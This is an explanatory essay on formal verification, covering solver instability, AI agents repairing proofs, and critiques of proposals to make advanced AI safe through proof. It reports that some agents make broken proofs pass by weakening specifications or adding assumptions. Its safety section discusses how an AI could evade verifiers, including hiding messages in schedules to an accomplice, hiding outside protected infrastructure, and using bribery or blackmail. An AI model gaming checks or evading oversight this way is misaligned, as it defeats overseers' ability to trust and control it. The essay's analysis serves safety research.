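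In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the assertions in several hundred solver problems to produce 60,000 equivalent versions, and ran them on the solvers Z3 and cvc5. They called a problem unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as the mean, or if the solver finished between roughly 5 and 95 per cent of the versions within the time limit. The share of unstable problems ranged from 0 to 9 per cent among randomly chosen problems, depending on the solver and the source, and from 1 to 29 per cent among problems that had already timed out on at least one solver. In some cases the original order took nearly 16 minutes and the best order took almost no time.

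The problems came from a solver competition, model checking and a related testing technique, so the rates may differ for Dafny or F*. But even a very low rate causes trouble in a large project. The security software that Philipp's agents wrote in SPARK has 49,280 proof obligations. If an upgrade broke one in 10,000, about five would fail, and someone would have to check whether each failure was a real bug.

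Donaldson cites a report by Amazon Web Services engineers that proofs of an authorisation engine became more fragile as the code grew, and eventually delayed deployments. The developers of Amazon's Cedar language first modelled it in Dafny, where small edits or minor tool updates made proofs time out, and later moved to Lean.

*Sundance* (2026), which presents a small new solver, lists the existing remedies. They include rewriting problems into a standard form and removing irrelevant assumptions, but none is a complete fix. A verifier could also ship with its own copy of a small solver, so that its developers control when the solver changes.

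### Maintenance before agents

seL4's developers have maintained their proofs since 2009. According to Donaldson, one early feature, a new mechanism for replying to messages, took about a person-year to re-verify, compared with about 25 for the first proof. By 2023 the proofs had grown to well over a million lines, as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) reports, so anyone who wants to verify a variant of the kernel has to reuse most of them.

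The hours spent repairing proofs don't capture the full burden of maintaining them, because developers also avoid changes that would break proofs. *QED at Large* quotes a 2013 review of seL4 that calls the system's verification "a powerful disincentive to changing the kernel."

A team verifying software that others are still developing must decide when to bring their changes into the version it is verifying. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) reports that the Verisoft XT project at first copied over every change in the production code, which took time away from verification. The alternative was to freeze one version and adapt the proofs in a single large step at the end, but this would leave the current product unverified until then.

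### How agents handle repair

The xv6 project provides the closest comparison with seL4's experience. Kaashoek and Zeldovich report 26 cases in which they changed the kernel and agents had to redo a proof. The median case took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, because the specification had changed too.

*Agentic Proof Automation* (Xu and Odersky, 2026) reports on a 14,000-line Lean project about a programming language's type system. Agents completed 43 of 48 repair tasks and needed human help on 8 per cent of the 48. A repair took 4.9 runs of the checker on average, compared with 8.3 for a new proof. This is some evidence against the claim that verifying a modified program is no easier than starting again. Xu and Odersky think the broken proof helps by showing the agent the intended approach.

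In one task, people had extended the language with operations for reading and writing memory, which broke proofs throughout the project. An agent fixed ten problems in one file in 14 minutes, but couldn't repair the proof of a theorem about hiding permissions that a program doesn't use. The theorem was false under the new rules, which let a program read any memory cell, even without permission. The agent marked the gap in the proof and reported it, and the researchers had the agent correct the rules.

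The largest record of repairs after tool upgrades comes from mathematics. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of 211 Lean projects that AI agents maintain. Of six upgrades to Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, the mildest broke 3 of 148 projects and the worst broke 100 of 143. The latest broke 97 of 191. Agents completed 95 of the 97 repair jobs, although the archive needed further work before everything compiled together. Ilin says AI wrote almost all of the paper, so the figures deserve some caution.

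Staying on an old version avoids this work but leaves any soundness bugs in its checker unfixed. Library developers can make an upgrade easier by keeping an old name as a pointer to the new one, which Lean supports (*Growing Mathlib*, 2025). Fast-changing libraries are also difficult for agents because a model's training ends at a fixed date, so it may use names that no longer exist (*Lean Refactor*, 2026).

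In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes how an agent repaired the proof of some code for copying memory safely, which he had proved seven years earlier. The code had not changed, but the proof failed with the latest version of the prover, and he expected the repair to take several days. With a few hints, the agent finished it in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover. It then revised the proof so that the prover could work at a lower effort setting, with a time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600. Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, and he reports one success on a small piece of well-annotated code. The edits are public, but he doesn't say how often such attempts fail.

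Ioannidis and colleagues also had agents port existing proofs to new frameworks and refactor them. They estimate that two weeks' work replaced about half a year's, but that figure also includes writing new verified code, so it doesn't show how much time agents save on maintenance alone. An agent also translated the xv6 proofs from Rocq to Lean, which may be the largest port so far. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say the translation took far less supervision than the original work.

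These reports are by people describing their own projects. Mandiga and Li ran a controlled study, but they measured how often proofs break and tested only a one-word repair. No controlled study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare agents with human experts at repairing the same broken proofs.

An agent can also make a broken proof pass by weakening the specification or adding an assumption, as some of the agents above did. The harness rules described earlier prevent most of this after a tool upgrade or code change. When the specification itself has to change, a person needs to review the new version.

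### Proofs that nobody reads

The developers of F* warn that agents can produce far more than people can check. *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026) describes more than 100,000 lines of specifications, code and proofs that agents wrote for about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures. The researcher in charge wrote none of these lines. A team could end up relying on software without anyone understanding why it is correct.

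To trust the result, people need to read only the final theorem, the definitions it uses, and the assumptions, including any axioms and any model of the hardware. They can skip the proof steps and lemmas, because a sound checker would have rejected any mistake in them.

Some tools can list the definitions that a theorem's statement depends on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used a Rocq command to count these definitions for their console theorem, and they came to roughly 4,600 lines. A more general theorem in the same project depends on 6,660 lines, partly because its statement uses concepts from the logic used for the proofs. A team can therefore reduce the number of lines people need to read by stating its main theorem in terms of behaviour that users can observe.

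This saving requires one theorem that covers the whole system. In a library of 50 algorithms, someone has to read every specification, because each is a final statement.

Proofs that nobody reads still take time to check. The Lean version of xv6's proofs is about half as long as the original and checks about five times as fast, partly because Lean itself is faster. But length alone is a poor guide to checking time. In Ilin's archive, removing 45,217 lines cut the build time by 3.3 per cent, while removing 513 lines of slow calculation cut it by 3.6 per cent. Another round of shortening removed 12,515 lines and made the build 5.4 per cent slower. Ilin timed each change only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

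Proofs that repeat the same steps take more work to repair when the code changes. If forty proofs each take an account apart by listing its fields, adding a `frozen` field breaks all forty. If they rely on one shared lemma instead, repairing that lemma may be enough. In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues describe AI-written proofs as often hard to maintain and reuse, and present an agent that reorganises finished proofs around shared lemmas.

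The notes that agents write for themselves are riskier to leave unread than the proofs, because no checker examines the notes. The xv6 project has 165,505 lines of such notes, including the unread note that described the gap in crash safety.

A team that can't read its own proofs depends on agents to maintain them. If the agents fail on a difficult change, someone has to work out how the proof is organised before they can help. The invariants are the best place to start, because they are the properties the new code must preserve.

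## The argument that proofs can make AI safe

Some researchers want proof to do much more than verify operating systems and encryption code. They want it to make advanced AI safe. Their proposals combine three claims:

- Proofs can secure the software and hardware around an AI.
- Proofs can limit what a neural network itself will do.
- Proofs can guarantee that an AI's actions do no harm in the world.

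Evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others. A proof that a program resists attack has to describe only that program and its inputs, but a proof that the program can't damage anything else would have to describe everything it might reach, including servers with undiscovered bugs. If the program's output goes to people, the proof would also have to describe how they react.

### The strongest claim

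Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only guaranteed way to keep control of an AI more intelligent than people. Their plan extends proof-carrying code from programs to machines. Powerful computers would run a program only if it came with a proof that it obeys agreed safety rules. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would contain secure hardware that checks for compliance before each action. A terrorist group might want an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The design program, the chips it runs on, the synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so any of them could stop the attack.

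They cite Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem to show that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. The theorem implies that if a safety property cannot be proved from a set of axioms, then some situation that the axioms allow violates the property. They conclude that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that situation and exploit it.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that anyone can find the violation. For example, anyone who guesses the key can open an encrypted file, so "nobody without the key can ever read this file" is false. Files still stay secret because guessing would take too long. The theorem also doesn't show that a safe system's proof is short enough to find. The axioms may leave out facts about the real machine, in which case the violation may be possible under the axioms but not on the machine.

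Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, present a broader version of the proposal. The 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their approach adds three components to an AI:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects;
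- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For example, suppose an AI drives a car towards a stationary obstacle. The specification is that the car never touches the obstacle. The world model assumes that the brakes always reduce the car's speed by at least 8 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at v metres per second can stop within v²/16 metres. At 20 metres per second, that is 25 metres.

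Every fifth of a second, the AI proposes an action, and the verifier allows it only if the car will still have room to stop afterwards. With the obstacle 30 metres away, the AI proposes to keep going at 20 metres per second. That would use up 4 metres and leave 26, which is enough, so the verifier allows it. The AI then proposes the same action again, but this would leave only 22 metres, which is too little to stop in, so the verifier blocks it and applies the brakes. "There is enough room to stop" is an invariant, meaning that it stays true at every step, so the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the AI proposes.

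Ammann, one of the 17 authors, describes this kind of design in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A simple backup controller can always recover from what an untrusted controller has just done. The design is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI.

Extending the guarantee from one car to AI in general takes five premises:

1. People can specify harm.
2. They can model the world accurately enough.
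3. Someone, or some AI, can find the proofs.
4. The proof checker is trustworthy.
5. Every consequential action passes through the check.

### Specifying harm

"Never give harmful advice" is harder to specify than "never touch the obstacle". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a chatbot's advice does harm can depend on many facts about the person and the situation, and that people disagree about borderline cases. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

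A measurable substitute for harm may fail once an AI optimises for it. Suppose a medical chatbot's specification requires that few of its users go to hospital within a week. The chatbot could meet this by persuading sick people to stay at home.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from 0 (none) to 7 (everything people want, in all contexts). At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but neural networks determine what some of its words refer to. For example, the formula might forbid injuring a person, while a network determines what counts as a person. The proof's guarantee would then depend on how accurately the network identifies people.

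Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses DNA synthesis to support the objection. To prove that a synthesis machine never makes a harmful sequence, someone would have to specify every way a sequence can harm a human body, such as by creating a new virus or by being inserted into a person's own cells.

Omohundro's answer is that engineers should design systems so that people can verify them. A synthesiser doesn't have to work out whether a sequence is harmful. It can require a digital signature from a committee that has reviewed the sequence, which changes the specification from

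*the machine never makes a sequence that would harm someone*

to

*the machine never makes a sequence without a valid signature from the committee.*

The new specification doesn't mention biology, and engineers could plausibly prove that the machine's software and circuits meet it. This would be an improvement, because many synthesisers on the market have no such control and the smallpox genome is public. But the proof would no longer rule out harm. The committee might approve a dangerous sequence by mistake, or an attacker might obtain signatures for several innocent-looking fragments and join them elsewhere.

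Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that other approaches to AI safety need formal objectives too, and that AI can help improve specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications conflict. Both points are fair, but other approaches don't usually come with a guarantee, so a slightly wrong objective undermines them less.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. One of his results is that even simplified versions of the problem an AI faces in checking the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Like undecidability, this result concerns the worst case, which designers can often avoid by building systems that are easy to check, but not when the difficulty lies in the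 outside world.

### Modelling the world

On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second, so stopping from 20 metres per second would take 100 metres. The car would crash even though the proof was still valid.

Dickson's central objection is that a proof applies to a system of symbols, not to physical things. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a formal tool to check the software for its landing on Mars. The proof ruled out certain software failures but not a faulty transistor or a bad landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

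Biology is much harder to model than a landing. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson concludes that nobody will soon be able to prove what a new virus would do to a person. A commenter on his essay objects that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something narrower, such as a synthesiser that can't make certain known pathogens.

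Ammann replies that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can be a *sound overapproximation*, which allows everything that could really happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. The car's model could assume only that the brakes slow the car by at least 2 metres per second every second. The proof would then hold on dry roads and on this much ice. But the more cautious model would make the car less useful, because at 26 metres from the obstacle the verifier would allow a speed of only about 10 metres per second, compared with 20 under the original model.

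This approach can restrict an AI much more when the model includes people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the model a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them. If the set includes every reaction a person might have, almost any sentence could lead to a harmful one, and the verifier would have to block nearly everything the AI wrote. To let the AI say anything, someone has to rule out some reactions as impossible, which is a claim about psychology that no proof can establish. A commenter on Ammann's reply asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another critic there calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible.

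Ammann also proposes a *run-time monitor*, which compares what happens with what the model predicted and switches to a safer mode if they differ. The same critic thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. That is too strong, since engineers often protect against the failure of an assumption they believe. But a monitor may react too late. For example, the monitor might detect the ice only when the car brakes, when the car needs 100 metres to stop and has only 26.

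Part of the dispute is about what "guarantee" means. Dickson says that supporters of the approach promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe calls this unfair, because a specification can itself set a limit on the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

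(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. The value of ε has to come from measurement or expert judgement, so the result is partly an estimate.

One suggested remedy is to deploy an AI for a short time and verify it again before each renewal. This helps only if each period provides data that makes the model more accurate. Otherwise, ten periods of 100 steps, each with a 90 per cent guarantee, still give an overall guarantee of 37 per cent.

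Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow. To carry out an attack, the AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the AI might propose. The AI's own model of the world may also be a neural network that nobody can read.

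Omohundro points out that engineers use mathematical models to design bridges, and that most of these bridges stand for a very long time. AI systems could follow the same design rules and prove that they had. But those rules are meant for designers who want the bridge to stand. A hostile designer could search for a bridge that follows every rule and still collapses. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand such an adversary. His remedy is more precise models and proofs, so the argument again depends on whether anyone can make the models good enough.

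### Finding the proofs and trusting the checker

The premise that AI can find the proofs has become much more plausible since 2023, when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI couldn't yet do what their plan required but soon would. The xv6 project supports their forecast for software, although agents still struggle to find the invariants of large systems. Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs, but he thought it would bring major improvements to modelling and specification only once it far exceeded human ability. Agents now draft specifications for software, but they have made no comparable progress in modelling human biology or society.

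Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to train proof-writing AIs safely by letting them interact only with a theorem prover and see only mathematics and computer science. Such an AI would learn little about people or the outside world, so it would have less opportunity to seek power. In practice, most agents that verify software are general-purpose models trained on a great deal of text about both.

Tegmark and Omohundro say that even the most powerful AI can't prove a false theorem. This is true in a consistent logic, but a real checker can have bugs, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

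Even a sound checker also can't confirm that a physical machine matches the one described in the proof, which Dickson considers a limit on every guarantee about physical systems. Someone who buys a synthesiser with a proof would still need to know that its circuits match the ones in the proof, with no manufacturing defect or secret back door. A person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't even inspect the machine. Dickson expects that such proofs would have to come with intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, lists the same problem as unsolved. She suggests building on cryptographic proofs that reveal only that a claim is true, on hardware that protects data during computation and on supply-chain security.

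### Getting every action through the check

Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards under which all sufficiently powerful hardware refuses to run unproved code. They note that one company's model leaked within a week of its release to academic researchers, and that anyone can run an open model on whatever hardware they can obtain. But chips already in use don't check proofs, and a country or company that ignored the standard could build more such chips. Omohundro accepts that a hostile AI might hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure. He thinks the most dangerous period is the one before everyone adopts that infrastructure.

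Actions can also pass the check and still do something the designers didn't intend. Suppose a company asks an AI for a delivery schedule, and a verifier confirms that the schedule gets every parcel delivered on time. If 1,024 schedules meet the specification equally well, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Over many schedules, the AI could pass a long message to an accomplice. This is a form of steganography, which means hiding one message inside another.

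When a specification allows exactly one answer, as with finding the largest element of an array, an AI can't send a message through its choice of answer. Most valuable work, such as writing a report or designing a drug, allows a huge number of acceptable answers. The commenter who asked about psychology also asked what fraction of economically valuable work AI could still do if people used it only where they could verify that an answer was correct and unique.

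### What can be proved of a neural network

A trained neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, so it is possible to prove things about it, as with any other program. A neural-network verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the set. For example, it might prove that a network will still correctly label a particular photograph of a stop sign if each pixel changes by up to 1 per cent.

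The following network has one input, x, and two neurons:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- output y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be anything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the output y must never exceed 0.15. The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity could have. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.1, so y lies between 0 and 0.2, which doesn't prove that y stays within 0.15.

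The limit is nevertheless correct. The interval method allowed both neurons to reach 0.1 at once, which would require x to be both 0.1 and −0.1. The verifier can rule this out by considering two cases. If x is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y = h₁, which is at most 0.1. If x is at most 0, then h₁ is 0 and y = h₂, which is also at most 0.1. The output is therefore at most 0.1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

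Each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could give 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. Better verifiers track how the neurons depend on one another and split cases only when necessary.

An early success was proving properties of neural networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft, so a proof could cover whole classes of encounters. Proofs about image networks usually cover only slight variations of particular pictures. In 2022, the field's annual competition added VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The tests ranged from changes to single pixels to very small changes to the whole image. The largest open language models have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many, and there appears to be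 no published proof of this kind for a whole model of that size.

Even a verifier that could handle such a model would need a useful theorem to prove. A proof about one photograph doesn't cover others. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 units, and proofs about small changes to known prompts would cover almost none of them. The theorem's output condition would also have to define a harmful answer, which is again the specification problem.

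Tegmark and Omohundro largely avoid the problem by expecting that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. They argue that the advantage of neural networks lies in how they learn, and that ordinary code can do the same job once the learning is over. In their plan, either an AI writes out what it has learned as code, or another AI extracts the code by studying the network's internal workings, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Researchers have extracted code from small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. Nobody seems to have replaced a capable language model with such code, and a model like that may not have a description short enough to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry that an AI may need human-level intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code, so the method might arrive too late.

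Other researchers leave the network as it is and prove properties of the system it controls. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but one can state that a self-driving car must not hit anyone. Ammann hopes to make such proofs easier with *neural certificates*. A certificate assigns each state a number that must fall as the system moves towards safety, much like the variant that shows a loop finishes. If a controller halves an error x at every step, x² is a certificate, because each step cuts it to a quarter. For complicated systems, an AI can learn the certificate, and a simpler program checks that it has the required property. The proof still depends on the equations that describe how the controlled system behaves.

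### The case for proving the software around an AI

The more modest claim, that proofs can secure software and hardware, doesn't require a definition of harm or a model of society. A new economic argument for it is that AI is making vulnerabilities cheap to find, as FM-Agent and the test of lean-zip showed.

A proof that a program has no flaws of a certain kind keeps its value as attackers improve, while the benefit of removing only some flaws can disappear. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, and an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If the owner removes 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to about 10 per cent. But if better AI then raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw to 10 per cent, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 65 per cent, slightly higher than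 before the repairs.

The owner can use the better AI too, and may find the last ten flaws first. So easier bug-finding doesn't automatically make proof a better choice than repeated testing and repair. Proof has the clearest advantage where updates are slow or a single successful attack would be disastrous, as in a power station.

The best evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers comes from HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Ammann reports that its verified components, including seL4, held up under sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. The approach was hard to extend to larger systems at the time because writing proofs took so much labour, which agents have now reduced.

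For AI safety, formally verified software could confine an agent's code, protect model weights from theft and keep records that an agent can't alter. The confinement could rest on isolation theorems like those proved for the seL4 kernel. Omohundro describes his aim as making infrastructure safe from attacks by AI, which is much closer to these uses than to proving that an AI is benevolent.

### What attackers would do instead

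Proving code correct gives attackers a reason to look elsewhere, starting with the unproved code around it, where both of the lean-zip bugs were. They can also exploit configuration mistakes, since a correct kernel can't protect a file if an administrator gives the wrong program access to it.

Attackers can also break into a system by deceiving people. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. An attacker who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials, so the break-in satisfies the specification. Requiring two people's approval would make this harder, but an attacker could deceive both people.

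Tegmark and Omohundro expect a powerful AI to use persuasion, bribery and blackmail, so they want to avoid giving small groups control of dangerous equipment. They propose secure hardware that acts only when precise conditions are met. Someone still has to write those conditions and update them as circumstances change, and whoever can do that becomes the AI's new target. They also propose rules for changing the conditions, such as a formally defined vote, but an AI could try to persuade the voters too.

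Proved software is still useful. If an attacker can no longer exploit a parser remotely and has to deceive an employee at each target, attacks become slower and harder to repeat on thousands of machines at once. AI may erode this benefit too, since it can write convincing messages cheaply. There seem to be no good measurements of how far proofs reduce the total number of successful attacks.

### ARIA's programme and the companies in the field

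The largest public test of the broader idea has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) predicted that people would eventually build auditable models of the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on. The programme aimed to build a *gatekeeper*, which would let a powerful AI's output affect the world only after it had been verified. It also aimed to persuade the world that advanced AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

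ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's founding director, David Dalrymple, explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he now expected many of the necessary abilities to appear anyway. With applications about to close, he also thought it more likely than not that no team would win.

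Ammann now directs the programme, and ARIA has made Dalrymple a technical advisor. Her plan of May 2026 moves the £18 million intended for specialised AI into open-source tools for modelling and proof. Her second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and its first application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet.

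The tools are for large numbers of agents working in parallel. Programs, specifications and proofs would be stored in a shared database that can reject any new entry that lacks a valid proof. Other teams are working on ways for people to review specifications, because Ammann expects these and the assumptions around them to become the main things people have to trust. ARIA has committed all the money for tools, but in May it still had some left for applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

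ARIA's plan still includes the physical world, and lists energy grids, medical devices and clinical trials as later applications. Guarantees for these would hold relative to a model. For climate science and epidemiology, ARIA suggests checking whether models are consistent, since proving them correct may be too difficult. This is considerably less ambitious than modelling everything that human flourishing depends on.

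Companies are mostly working on the kinds of proof that ARIA has moved towards. Amazon, Microsoft and secunet use proof to secure software, and Harmonic, Logical Intelligence and AdaCore develop tools for doing so. None of this work is meant to prove that an AI will do no harm.

Even critics of the larger proposal tend to see value in this work. Dickson recommends continuing to verify the code that runs power plants and water treatment, and one sceptical commenter on Ammann's reply thinks software security is the part of the plan most worth saving. Ammann doesn't treat proof as a replacement for making AI systems trustworthy in themselves. Her plan lists as open questions how much agents can help if they aren't reliable and aligned with their users' aims, and whether the best models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.
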